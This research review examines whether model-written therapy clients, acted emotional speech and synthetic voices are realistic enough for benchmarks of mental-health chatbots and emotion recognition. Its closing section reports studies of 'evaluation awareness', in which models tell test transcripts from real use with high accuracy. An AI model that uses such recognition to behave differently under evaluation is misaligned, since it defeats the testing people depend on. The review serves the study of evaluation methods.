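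The method uses a dictionary that rates words from −1 to 1 on how pleasant they are (valence), how much energy they convey (arousal) and how much control they suggest (dominance). A window of ten words moves through the session one word at a time, and the average ratings inside it form an emotional arc. The calculation is easy to repeat, but word ratings can miss the meaning of a sentence, since "happy" counts as pleasant even in "I'm not happy".

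The paper's main conclusion is that real sessions vary more emotionally than synthetic ones, but the evidence for this is strongest for counsellors. Real clients varied slightly more in arousal, while synthetic clients varied more in valence (0.152 against 0.131), although the valence difference was statistically significant in only one of the ten samples. A benchmark that tests a chatbot as the counsellor needs realistic clients, and the evidence that synthetic clients are emotionally flatter is mixed.

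A clearer difference is that synthetic clients returned to their usual valence faster than real clients after a change. The difference was significant in all ten samples and fits the quick recoveries in PSI-Bench.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also aligned pairs of sessions in time and correlated their arcs. The average correlation for client valence was 0.215 between two synthetic sessions and 0.015 between two real ones. This suggests that synthetic clients followed a weak common path, while real clients shared almost none.

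The correlation between real and synthetic clients was 0.014, which the paper treats as a sign that the synthetic clients failed to imitate real ones. But the correlation between two real clients was no higher, so even a perfect simulator would probably get a result near zero.

### Prolonged Exposure therapy

In Prolonged Exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients retell a traumatic memory in detail until it becomes less distressing. The therapist asks for a distress rating about every five minutes. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compares 200 real sessions, recorded with the patients' consent, with 200 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

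In the abstract of the version published at EMNLP, a language processing conference, BN and colleagues report nearly equal readability scores for synthetic (89.2) and real (88.1) sessions. They also report that speakers alternated at almost the same rate. Neither result is much evidence that the synthetic sessions are realistic. Readability formulas are usually based on word and sentence length, and the researchers had merged consecutive turns by the same speaker, which forces the speakers in any two-person conversation to alternate.

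Real turns were much longer, averaging 69 words (standard deviation 136), compared with 23 words (standard deviation 19) for synthetic turns. PSI-Bench found the opposite, that simulated patients wrote too much. The results probably differ because patients in exposure therapy describe a trauma aloud, sometimes at great length, whereas most of the human messages in PSI-Bench come from typed chats. Synthetic clients therefore don't produce overly long turns in every setting, and a benchmark maker needs to compare them with people in the same kind of conversation.

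On seven measures specific to the therapy, including emotional engagement and how the therapist handled avoidance, BN and colleagues found that the LLM-written sessions differed from the real ones. The p-values were very low, which in the test they used indicates a difference between groups, but they described the results as strong alignment with the real data. For emotional engagement, the test statistic implies that one group, apparently the real sessions, scored higher in 98% of all possible pairings of a real session with an LLM-written one. The size of the statistics also suggests that the tests used about 50 sessions from each group instead of 200.

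The change in distress ratings over a session did not differ significantly between the real and synthetic sessions. The evidence of poor distress monitoring comes from reading the synthetic sessions, in one of which the therapist used the rating scale improperly. In other examples, the therapist took over telling the story, let the client avoid the memory, or interrupted the retelling to reflect on it. Even a remark that may seem kind, such as "That's a really powerful insight", pulls the client out of the memory at the wrong moment.

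A licensed psychotherapist reviewed these examples, which show that a fluent session can be clinically wrong but not how often this happens. Human therapists also make mistakes, but the paper reports no matching review of the real sessions.

### Why synthetic clients behave this way

One proposed cause is safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful output. Hoang and colleagues, citing earlier work, think it limits how well a model can imitate depressed speech. Another is training to be a helpful assistant, which could also make a model a cooperative client. *Move by Move* (2026) suggests that this training may be why models acting as therapists asked questions more than they did anything else. Comparing the same model before and after the training would test either idea directly, but Hoang and colleagues did not do this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues list other possible causes, such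 as prompts that encourage exaggerated emotion, but did not test them either.

A third cause, for which there is better evidence, is that the simulator's instructions usually contain the client's whole story. In *PatientAct* (2026), Sabour, NG and colleagues built a simulator that holds back parts of the profile until the therapist has earned enough trust. A client might mention poor sleep early but keep a childhood rejection private until much later.

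They then removed this feature and put the full profile in the prompt. Both versions used GPT-4o, so the model's training was the same. On a five-point scale, scores from raters with a background in psychology fell from 4.15 to 3.40 for the pace of disclosure and from 3.82 to 2.78 for the quality of the client's resistance. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) reports the same difficulty in controlling disclosure when the model has the whole profile, and its simulator reveals at most one new item per turn.

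The prompt is therefore one reason simulated clients open up too soon. But Sabour and colleagues compared simulators with each other, not with real clients, so their experiment can't show how much of the gap would remain. Resistance scores also fell, to 2.98, when they kept the hidden profile but removed the steps in which the model decides how the client feels and behaves. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) instead fine-tunes a simulator on examples of resistance from real interactions.

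### How real the real sessions are

Most of these comparisons lack transcripts of ordinary treatment. Of the 1,398 human conversations in PSI-Bench, 923 are crowdworker chats from ESConv, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their human data are acted or crowdsourced. KokoroChat is role-play. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe their CBT sessions as authentic, but they searched for videos using terms that included "CBT role play", the videos averaged 16 minutes, and 91% of the clients had a positive attitude to the session. Only the Prolonged Exposure study used recordings of consenting patients in treatment.

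If actors and volunteers cooperate more than ordinary clients do, these studies understate how unrealistic synthetic clients are. Demonstration videos may also show more dramatic change than ordinary sessions, which would make the gap in recovery look too small. But people who perform for a camera may differ from patients in other ways, so researchers can't simply adjust the numbers upwards.

The human clients were also talking to human counsellors, while the simulated patients in PSI-Bench talked to a model. In the paper's published examples, that model often asked two or three open questions in one message, which anyone might answer at greater length. Hoang and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with a different counsellor, but that counsellor was also a model. To separate the client's behaviour from the counsellor's, researchers would have to have real and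 simulated clients talk to the same chatbot.

Some of the results, though not the counts of words and turns, depend on labels from language models. In PSI-Bench, the model's labels matched the professionals' majority view for 80% of messages on progress and 85% on emotional tone. For Qi and Inaba's labels of what clients were doing, chance-corrected agreement was about .55 between the model and each of two human annotators, almost as high as the .58 between the annotators themselves, but this was measured on only five conversations. This accuracy is adequate for detecting large differences. But a model might mislabel terse human messages more often than fluent synthetic ones, so researchers should report agreement separately for human and synthetic messages.

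Language models are less reliable at judging realism. When Sabour and colleagues removed the steps that decide the client's feelings and behaviour from their simulator, GPT-5.4 rated it higher on all five qualities, while human raters rated it lower on all five. A developer who relied on GPT-5.4's ratings would have chosen the version that people found less realistic.

### Limited uses for synthetic sessions

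Synthetic text can still be suitable when a study doesn't need every aspect of a real conversation. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a system could infer about someone from a conversation about mental health. Checking the inferences required knowing the true answers, and collecting these from real people would have created the privacy risk being studied.

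The researchers took 240 profiles from a national health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person. They told it to write briefly, treat personal details as private and deflect sensitive questions. Overall disclosure was comparable to that in HOPE, a set of counselling transcripts from public videos. Careful instructions can evidently correct at least the problem of excessive disclosure. The researchers describe the conversations as a controlled environment, not a replacement for real counselling data.

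Simulators can also be good at sticking to the facts they are given. In *DiaCBT* (2025), three experts rated simulated clients as very accurate representations of their profiles. This accuracy is useful for testing how a chatbot responds once someone has said they have a suicide plan and pills in the house. It doesn't make the clients realistic, since a client can recite an accurate profile in the first message. Testing whether the chatbot would find out about the plan and the pills requires clients who don't volunteer them.

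## Comparing acted and synthetic emotional speech with spontaneous speech

Clients written by language models tend to state their feelings outright, and actors may do something similar with their voices. Actors supply many of the recordings researchers use to test speech emotion recognition, the task of inferring from a voice how someone feels or seems to feel. A voice-based crisis service needs systems that detect fear or despair in callers who aren't acting, so it matters whether results from actors apply to those callers.

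### The dispute over actors

Critics of acted recordings have long argued that actors stereotype and exaggerate emotion. *Desperately Seeking Emotions* (Batliner, Fischer and colleagues, 2000) provided some early evidence that this affects machines. The researchers wanted an automatic telephone service to detect when a customer was getting angry and pass the call to a human. Their classifiers relied on prosody, the pitch, loudness and timing of speech.

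*How to find trouble in communication* (Batliner, Fischer and colleagues, 2002) compares three kinds of German speech. One experienced speaker acted out irritation at a malfunctioning machine. Less experienced speakers read neutral and angry sentences aloud. A third group tried to book appointments with what they thought was an automatic system, while a hidden operator followed a fixed schedule of misunderstandings and useless answers. The classifiers did best on the actor and worst on the people booking appointments, and the paper gives figures for single words.

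| Speech | Emotional words identified | Neutral words identified |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | 91.5% | 95.6% |
| People reading sentences aloud | 71.6% | 82.0% |
| Users of a failing system | 70.6% | 75.4% |

Most of the decline is between the single actor and the readers, who were also pretending. Moving from one voice to many probably explains much of it. From readers to users, the rate fell by only 1 point for emotional words and about 7 for neutral ones, but the labels also changed. In the users' recordings, a word counted as "emotional" if an annotator had marked its prosody as unusual, for example because the speaker lengthened a syllable or articulated very clearly. A classifier that works from prosody should find such words more easily than words merely spoken in anger, so the users' anger may have been harder to detect than the table suggests.

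In *Recognition of emotion in a realistic dialogue scenario* (Huber, Batliner and colleagues, 2000), a classifier tested only on speakers new to it separated angry from neutral utterances about 86% of the time in acted speech, but only 66% of the time in speech from users of a failing system. A broader test, which used simpler features and covered all 39 users in turn, averaged 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

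The users had other ways to show irritation. When the system told one man, for no reason, that an appointment at four in the morning was impossible, he explained that nobody needed that slot. When the system repeated this later, he called it a "snore-bag" and repeated his proposal. The actor, by contrast, signalled anger mostly by lengthening an important word. Batliner and colleagues concluded that a service should look for any sign of trouble, including repetition and swearing, not only an angry tone.

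Busso and Narayanan (2008) replied in *Recording audio-visual emotional databases from actors* that the main problem may be how researchers elicit the emotion, not their use of actors. Scherer and Bänziger take a similar position in *On the use of actor portrayals in research on emotional expression*. Some researchers give actors only the name of an emotion, but Scherer and Bänziger expect more believable results from detailed scenarios or from method acting, in which the actor draws on a remembered feeling.

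They also doubt that the alternatives are as natural as they look. Strong emotions are rare. When researchers asked a sample of Swiss residents about their most important emotion of the previous day, only about 2–3% named feelings such as sadness or fear. Ethical rules usually limit recording to public settings, where people control what they show, and they control it more when a microphone is present. The emotions researchers induce in a laboratory are generally weak.

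Scherer and Bänziger distinguish two influences on emotional expression. Bodily arousal changes the voice whether or not the speaker wants it to, while social expectations and the speaker's aims move it towards a form that others will understand. Everyday expression usually mixes the two, so they reject a sharp division between acted and natural speech. But they recommend acted recordings only for studying the shared signals people use to communicate emotion, not for studying spontaneous expression, so their recommendation doesn't extend to a benchmark for distressed callers.

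### Can listeners hear the difference?

*Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice* (Jürgens, Grass and colleagues, 2015) reports the largest of three experiments on this question. The researchers took 80 short clips from German radio interviews in which people were angry, afraid, joyful or sad, and had 42 trained actors and 39 people without professional training re-enact them. Each person had a description of the situation and a longer transcript, and could try as often as they liked. The researchers asked the actors to imagine the situation and not to use their stage voices. They then played 128 listeners segments of about two seconds from the originals and re-enactments, chosen so that the words didn't reveal the emotion.

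Listeners recognised the authentic clips as authentic 72.7% of the time. They recognised the actors' clips as acted 57.5% of the time, and the untrained speakers' clips 49.1% of the time, so training made the acting slightly easier to detect. The acted emotions were not generally clearer than the authentic ones. Listeners choosing among four emotions named the right one in 46% of authentic clips, 45% of actors' clips and 43% of untrained speakers' clips. Anger was easier to recognise in the actors' clips, while joy and sadness were easier to recognise in the authentic clips.

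These results are evidence against the view that acting always produces a caricature. But pitch varied by about 23 Hz in the authentic clips, compared with 31 Hz in the actors' and 33 Hz in the untrained speakers', although reading from a transcript may have caused some of the difference. A model could detect such a difference even where listeners can't, so a recording that people mistake for authentic is not necessarily a fair substitute for spontaneous speech when testing models.

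Krahmer and Swerts, in *On the Role of Acting Skills for the Collection of Simulated Emotional Speech* (2008), found much more exaggeration. They put some Dutch speakers into a good or bad mood by having them read 40 increasingly cheerful or gloomy sentences. Other speakers had to sound cheerful while reading the gloomy sentences, or gloomy while reading the cheerful ones. Forty judges then watched silent video of each person's last sentence and rated the emotion from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

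People in an induced good mood received an average rating of 4.69, people without acting experience who pretended to be cheerful received 4.70, and experienced actors received 5.71. For low mood, the averages were 3.29, 2.89 and 2.40, in the same order. The actors' ratings were the furthest from those of the unacted expressions for both moods. The judges heard no sound, so this is mainly evidence about faces. In a follow-up with Czech judges who didn't know Dutch, acted expressions also seemed stronger in sound alone, but the difference was smaller. The comparison may also overstate how much actors exaggerate, since a mood induced by reading sentences is probably milder than one caused by a real event.

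In the third experiment, the same people first felt an emotion and then acted it. Audibert, Aubergé and Rilliard, in *How we are not equally competent for discriminating acted from spontaneous expressive speech* (2008), used recordings of French actors who thought they were testing language-learning software. While the actors spoke one-word or two-word commands, a hidden operator manipulated their results to please or annoy them. Immediately afterwards, the actors used the same words to act out the feelings they reported having had. Thirty-three people heard or watched 24 pairs of spontaneous and acted recordings from four actors and chose the spontaneous one in each pair.

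Individual scores ranged from 32.7% to 80.6% (guessing gives 50%). The lowest scores are unlikely to result from guessing, so some listeners probably mistook the acted version for the real one fairly consistently. With sound alone, just under four in five listeners were right more than half the time. Listeners did best on pairs where the acted version sounded much more intense than the spontaneous one (a correlation of .745).

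The experiments give some support to Busso and Narayanan. The actors who were given a scenario came close to real speech, while those who had to contradict their lines exaggerated. But the studies also differ in language, emotions and medium. A direct test would have the same actors perform the same emotions under several kinds of instruction, and none of the three studies did this.

### How the emotion arose in the main corpora

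Four collections of recordings, or corpora, illustrate the range of methods.

| Corpus | Speakers | How the emotion arose |
|---|---|---|
| EMO-DB | 10 German actors | Imagined a situation and spoke ten fixed sentences |
| RAVDESS | 24 professional actors | Performed eight emotional states on two fixed sentences |
| IEMOCAP | 10 actors, in pairs | Performed scripted dialogues or improvised |
| MSP-Podcast | People speaking on podcasts | Talked for an audience, not for the dataset |

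Of the four, only MSP-Podcast records people speaking for their own reasons. But podcast guests know that strangers will listen, and few are in crisis.

EMO-DB shows how selection can make a corpus easier. Researchers recorded it in an echo-absorbing room in Berlin in 1998 to study the phonetics of emotion, and over 3,000 studies have since used it. Twenty judges listened to 816 recordings, and the public version kept only the 535 for which at least 80% of the judges recognised the intended emotion. Nearly half of the sad recordings failed this test. Modern systems have achieved near-perfect results on the public version.

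In *EmoDB 2.0*, Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues (2025) released the missing 281 recordings. A simple classifier trained on the clear recordings had an average recall (the share of each emotion's clips it identified) of 89% on clear recordings from new speakers and 83% when the ambiguous ones were included. Adding the ambiguous recordings to the training data raised these figures to 95% and 90%, so they improved the classifier even though they made the test harder.

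The judges also rated how natural each speaker sounded, and these ratings rose with the share of judges who recognised the emotion (a correlation of about .82). Naturalness ratings may therefore partly reflect how clearly the emotion is expressed. A frightened caller who sounds only tired might score low on both recognition and naturalness. Burkhardt and colleagues defend acted corpora as clean, clear material for comparing methods, but accept that speakers who don't feel an emotion tend to overact it.

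### Voices the model has already heard

Many published scores are too high even as measures of how well systems recognize acted emotion. Researchers often divide a corpus at random, so recordings of the same actor end up in both the training set and the test set, a problem called speaker leakage. *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) measures its effect on seven systems from five papers by comparing each system's accuracy with shared speakers to its accuracy with speakers absent from the training set. Across 21 combinations of system and corpus, accuracy was between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points lower without shared speakers.

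| System | Corpus | Familiar speakers | New speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 system | EMO-DB | 96.8% | 89.9% |
| wav2vec2 system | RAVDESS | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| EmoFormer | RAVDESS | 91.5% | 55.2% |
| EmoFormer | EARS (107 speakers) | 80.4% | 49.6% |
| Convolutional network | SAVEE (4 speakers) | 88.1% | 25.0% |

Random guessing would score between 12% and 15%. The drops are measured from the audit's own results with familiar speakers, which were sometimes lower than the published ones. For three related networks on RAVDESS, the published average was 94.0%, while the audit obtained 83.3% with familiar speakers and 38.7% with new speakers.

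Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that the worst-affected systems mainly learned to recognise speakers. This can't be the whole explanation, because every actor in these corpora performed every emotion, so knowing who is speaking doesn't reveal the emotion. The systems more likely learned how each actor performs anger or sadness.

Two other things contributed to the largest drops. Several of the original papers had made altered copies of recordings, for example by shifting the pitch, before dividing them into training and test sets. The test with familiar speakers reproduced this, so it could include near-copies of training recordings, while the test with new speakers used only originals. Also, once SAVEE's test speaker was set aside, at most three voices remained for training. The wav2vec2 system used no altered copies, so its drops of 7 to 26 points are a better guide to the effect of new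 voices. It was built on a model already trained on a large amount of unlabelled speech, which may be why its drops were smaller.

The ranking also changed, with EmoFormer beating the wav2vec2 system by about 7 points on RAVDESS when the speakers were familiar and losing to it by about 16 when they were new. A service that chose between them by the usual kind of score, which comes from familiar speakers, would have picked the one that did worse on new speakers, and nearly everyone who calls a crisis line is new to the system. The results for new speakers still come from actors, though, so they are probably closer to an upper limit on performance with real callers than to a forecast of it.

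### From acted to natural speech

A model trained on actors might adjust to other speakers once it is in use. In *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Dong, Jia and Dang (2026) tested 11 adaptation methods that need neither labels for the new speech nor the original training data, which would suit a service with private calls. They trained a model on the scripted dialogues in IEMOCAP and tested it on the improvised ones, with four emotions to choose from. Accuracy was 51.3% without adaptation, 51.5% with the best method and 46.1% with the worst.

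Actors performed both halves, although Dong and colleagues describe the experiment as a move from acted to natural emotion. In the improvised half, the actors recalled a memory and expressed an emotion the researchers had specified. The experiment therefore tests a move from one kind of acting to another. According to the paper, the improvised emotions are often more intense than the scripted ones, whereas critics of acting expect real emotion to be less intense than acted emotion. A method that had succeeded in this experiment might still have failed on real callers.

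The result also doesn't show how much the change of style reduced accuracy, because the study has no matching model trained on improvised speech. In a separate test on IEMOCAP speakers who weren't in the training data, accuracy was 67.1%, but the training data also differed. When models were transferred between IEMOCAP and RAVDESS, which are both acted, accuracy before adaptation was only 37.8% in one direction and 50.0% in the other. Differences in recording, wording and performance can evidently reduce accuracy as much as the difference between acted and natural speech.

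The Interspeech 2025 speech conference held a challenge on recognising emotion in naturalistic conditions. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (Dutta, 2026) describes an entry that sorted recordings into eight emotions by combining models of the sound, models of an automatic transcript, and models that use both. Batliner and colleagues also advised combining prosody with what people say, but in their own tests, adding word types and the purpose of each utterance raised accuracy on speech from the failing system's users only from 73.2% to 74.2%.

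Large general-purpose models can also misjudge the emotion in a voice. Dutta describes a recording that all six annotators heard as fearful. Gemini 3, with reasoning turned on, labelled the speaker happy and gave a mistaken explanation. A crisis service would want to know how often this happens, which one recording can't show.

### What researchers say their systems are for

Recordings often don't match the intended uses. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 papers on speech emotion recognition and compared each paper's stated uses with its data. Sixteen papers mentioned healthcare, nearly always mental health. Eleven of these tested their systems on almost entirely acted speech. Of the other five, three used only data collected for the purpose, and two used SUSAS, a corpus of speech under simulated and actual stress.

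IEMOCAP appeared in 41% of the papers, including at least one for each kind of stated use. The most common aim, in 42% of papers, was to make voice assistants and other machines respond better to people, but none of the six most popular corpora was built for that. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that people express emotion more subtly to chatbots than to each other, which fits how users behaved in the appointment experiment.

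They also point out that the labels usually come from listeners, so a system trained on them learns to predict the emotion listeners perceive rather than the one the speaker feels. These differ most when the speaker is hiding distress. A benchmark that claimed to measure despair could therefore have poor construct validity even if its recordings were realistic.

The review is limited because 50 of the 88 papers come from Interspeech and a single reader classified most of them. Wong and colleagues accept that shared corpora make it easier to compare methods. They suggest that researchers who want to build machines that respond to emotion record consenting people talking to a simulated system, much as Batliner and colleagues did.

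### Benchmarks for spoken dialogue

Newer benchmarks test whole systems that take speech as input and reply. In EchoMind, the user's voice is synthetic. HumDial-EIBench uses human voices, but the speakers read scripts written by a language model.

Synthetic voices let a tester control tone in a way that spontaneous speech doesn't. The tester can present the same sentence in a cheerful voice and a shaky one, and any consistent difference in the replies must come from the sound. This is a good test of whether a system responds to tone at all, but it doesn't show whether the system would detect the tone of a real caller, whose fear may be fainter or take a different form. If the speech generator was trained on actors' speech, it may also reproduce their habits.

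Having people read the scripts brings back human voices but leaves the other problems. The readers have no emotion of their own about the matter, and the scripts may still show the usual faults of model-written clients, such as explaining too much too soon. Readers also can't react as the users of the failing system did, by swearing at it or repeating a request more insistently. A script can include a repeated request only if its writer expects the system to fail.

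A benchmark can compare its results with results on human recordings, as SCENEBench, OmniVChat and EmoS do. The value of this check depends on how many recordings it uses and what people recorded. With 100 recordings, a score of 70% has a 95% margin of about 9 points either way, so the check could reveal a large drop in scores like those in the speaker audit, but not a small one. It could also confirm a large gap between two models, but not reliably rank models with similar scores. If people only record the benchmark's own scripts, matching scores show that the synthetic voice had little effect on the scores, but the effects of the scripted words and the missing emotion remain untested.

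The design that Jürgens and colleagues used with listeners would separate the effects of acting from those of the synthetic voice. Researchers could record spontaneous speech from consenting speakers, have actors re-enact the transcripts, generate synthetic versions of the same words, and test each system on all three versions. Any difference between the synthetic and acted versions would come from the generated voice, and any difference between the acted and spontaneous versions would come from the acting.

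## Can people or the tested models recognise a simulated conversation?

Listeners in Jürgens and colleagues' experiment often mistook acted speech for authentic speech, although the acted speech varied measurably more in pitch. Benchmark makers still often check realism by asking people whether the conversations seem realistic, because this is quick and doesn't require a large collection of real conversations. The answers are evidence that a conversation is believable, but much weaker evidence that a whole benchmark resembles its deployment or that the tested model will respond as it would to a real user.

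### Telling simulated patients from real ones

In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. The researchers then built a patient simulator with separate parts for clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing if half the conversations were real.

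Because the parts are separate, an experimenter can keep the illness the same and change only how the patient talks about it. Matos and colleagues used five patient personae to test how well four language models judged the urgency of a problem, in 1,164 cases graded by clinicians. Communication style could significantly change the models' decisions. A benchmark with only cooperative, articulate patients would miss this effect. It would also be hard to measure with real patients, because they can't each describe the same chest pain in five ways. How much the effect matters in use depends on how many patients communicate in each way, which the graders' 55% doesn't measure.

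People can also score near 50% accuracy by calling almost everything human. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, showed 50 psychology students 20 extracts from medical interviews. In ten, a person answered the doctor, and in the other ten GPT-4o answered the same doctor's questions. Half the students first read a hint that computer-written answers tend to be more formal and detailed, with fewer fillers such as "um".

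| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers identified | 78% | 85% |
| GPT-4o answers identified | 32% | 52% |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 68% |

Without advice on spotting the model, the students mistook about two thirds of GPT-4o's answers for human ones. A few sentences of advice made them much better at it, so poor detection can reflect the judges' inexperience as much as the simulator's quality. The "human" patients were also doctors playing a part, so the students were comparing two kinds of simulation.

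Judges who know the person being imitated may be better at recognising simulated replies. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers chose some simulated replies more often than the replies a particular person had written, while seven of that person's acquaintances chose the real replies most often. The groups are tiny, but the result is plausible. Counsellors who work on a text line are probably better judges of simulated texters than clinicians who have only met patients face to face.

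### Ratings of realism

Some studies ask people to rate conversations rather than guess their source. For *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), a language model wrote 2,240 conversations between users and chatbots, many with a chatbot that acted as a friend or partner. In the first of two studies, 628 American adults rated the simulated conversations as more natural than real ones by 0.23 points on a five-point scale.

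However, they were rating the chatbot, so the result is only weak evidence of whether the simulated users were realistic. The comparison also used only 70 real conversations. Thirty-nine came from a forum for users of the companion app Replika, and only these differed significantly from the simulated ones. Another 30 came from EmpatheticDialogues, in which both speakers are crowdworkers, so a person was in the chatbot's role.

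Even with better data, it would be a sign of a mismatch if simulated conversations were rated higher than real ones. If real Replika conversations seem odd to outsiders, a faithful imitation should seem equally odd. Benchmark makers should therefore try to match the ratings of real conversations, even when those ratings are low.

Clinicians gave mixed ratings to the simulated users in VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians who read a small set of early conversations generally considered the users highly realistic. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) reports a larger check of 90 conversations, which combined ten user profiles with three models playing the user and three chatbots. On a scale of 1 to 5, the median rating was 4 for how realistically the users presented their problems and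 3 for how realistically they communicated. Clinicians' comments suggested that repetition was the least realistic feature. The developers have since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already said, which appears to help.

In the same study, an LLM judge agreed closely with the clinicians' majority view of whether the chatbots had behaved safely. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.81, compared with 0.77 between individual clinicians. This is good evidence for the scoring but not for the realism of the conversations, because the judge and the clinicians read the same transcripts and could agree perfectly about a conversation that no real person would have.

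The check also showed that the simulated users often didn't follow their instructions about disclosure. Each profile specified a low, moderate or high level of openness about suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, when about a third would match by chance. Ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level more often, 71.6% of the time, although in most of the mismatches the clinician saw less risk than the designers intended. Breaking down the chatbots' results by intended disclosure would therefore mislabel many of the conversations. This is a serious fault in a suicide benchmark because chatbots are most likely to miss the risk in guarded users.

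*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated patients' messages with messages written by people. Ten psychologists posed as patients with assigned profiles, and each talked to an AI clinician in 25-minute sessions. The researchers took 432 of the psychologists' messages and had GPT-5 write its own versions under four different sets of instructions. They then converted all the messages to embeddings and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. The full instructions, which included a patient profile and style rules, produced messages that were closest on average to the psychologists' messages. Without the style rules, GPT-5's messages were almost ten times as long as the human ones.

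The experiment shows that the instructions helped, but the psychologists were acting and may describe symptoms more clearly than patients do. The distances are also only a rough guide, because the mapping method, t-SNE, is designed to keep similar items together and can distort longer distances.

In one area of the map, which contained moments when the patient didn't immediately agree or engage, most of the messages came from people. The psychologists on the project likewise reported that simulated patients shared very openly and consistently accepted suggestions. Some were caricatures, such as a 60-year-old lawyer, troubled by an old case, who always sounded ominous. When Pombal and colleagues added more restrictions on style, the patients became too similar.

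### One convincing patient, repeated

Someone who reads a single conversation can judge whether a real person might have written it. But even if every conversation from a simulator seems real, the full set can still fail to represent most of the people who use a service.

Simulated conversations can be impossible to tell from real ones and still represent few of a service's users. Suppose that a text line's users fall into 100 equally common types, and that a simulator always reproduces, word for word, one real conversation with a woman who has just lost her job. Researchers show each of 200 clinicians a single conversation, half of them real and half from the simulator. The clinicians can only guess which kind they have, because the simulated conversation is an exact copy of a real one. But a benchmark made of 1,000 copies of it tests only one of the 100 types, so a chatbot that treats this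 woman well will get a perfect score even if it treats the other 99 types badly.

Anyone who had read many conversations from each source would see the problem at once. If they labelled every conversation of her type "simulated" and the rest "real", they would be right about all the simulated conversations and 99% of the real ones, or 99.5% overall. The classifier two-sample test has the same advantage over single judgments because the classifier learns from many examples of both kinds. In *ConvApparel* (2026), a study of simulated clothes shoppers, a trained classifier detected every simulator.

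Weak clues also add up over many conversations. Suppose judges are right 55% of the time about both real and simulated conversations, and their errors are independent. If they read 101 conversations from one source, their majority verdict will be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 conversations, that rises to about 99.9%. Real and simulated sets can therefore differ consistently even when people can hardly tell whether a single conversation is real.

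*The Average Patient* (2026) reports a milder version of the repeated patient in 17 language models. The researchers had each model answer standard questionnaires as a patient, then compared the answers with those of real people who had the same total score. One questionnaire asks how often someone has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". Two people can score 15 in very different ways, for example with five symptoms nearly every day or eight less frequent ones.

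The models nearly always produced the second pattern. Among simulated patients with scores from 15 to 24, at least 99% had all the first eight symptoms, compared with 47% to 62% of real people with the same scores. Across the questionnaires, real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as those of simulated patients. A clinician who read only one simulated patient's answers would have little reason to suspect a simulation, since many real people also have all eight symptoms.

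This is partly because simulated patients can differ only through their instructions or randomness in the model's answers. Instructions that name one of four levels of severity can distinguish at most four kinds of patient, and the models' answers to each question varied little. More detailed instructions helped only partly. When the models played 400 different clients from Cactus, the synthetic therapy dataset, only 43% to 68% of their patterns of answers to the depression questionnaire were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real people.

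Acting doesn't seem to be the reason that models playing patients answer "not at all" less often than real patients. In one of the datasets, students pretended to have an injury to get money off their tuition fees. They answered "not at all" about 0.9 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same scores, while no model did so more than 0.37 times as often. Only 39 students were pretending, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that people who play patients keep more of the natural variety in answers than models do.

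The uniformity also weakens tests of other systems. An AI interviewer assessed simulated patients whose instructions gave only a severity. These patients had almost every symptom, so an interviewer that always reported every symptom would have done just as well. When the instructions contained a real person's symptoms, the AI interviewer identified 96% to 98% of them correctly, whereas one that always reported every symptom would have scored 81%. The interviews based on real people's symptoms also had half to two thirds as much variety as the original answers. Most of the real data came from general surveys, so people in treatment may vary differently. However, in a dataset from a depression trial, models were also more likely than real patients to report all nine symptoms.

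Simulated users are also too agreeable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), they routinely agreed with the chatbot and praised it, while 90% of real users got the lowest possible score on a measure of flattering or readily agreeing with it. One very agreeable user is quite believable, so the problem is easier to see across a whole benchmark. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore proposes comparing whole sets of conversations on eight features, including length, emotion, feedback and errors.

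Benchmark makers still rely on small numbers of individual judgments. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations about adolescent mental health, four clinicians read ten conversations to help choose between two simulators. This is a sensible way to pick the better simulator, but ten conversations can't show whether the simulated teenagers vary as much as real ones. Hoang and colleagues checked PSI-Bench with expert rankings that compared simulated patients two at a time, and these rankings have the same limitation.

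An easy improvement would be to give judges bundles of conversations and ask which bundle came from real people. In the VERA-MH check, five randomly chosen conversations would include two with the same profile about two thirds of the time, so judges would have a good chance of noticing the repetition.

### Models that recognise a test

The chatbot being tested may respond to signs of simulation that people overlook. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness".

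In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether nine leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives their best overall result as an AUROC of 0.83. This is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task.

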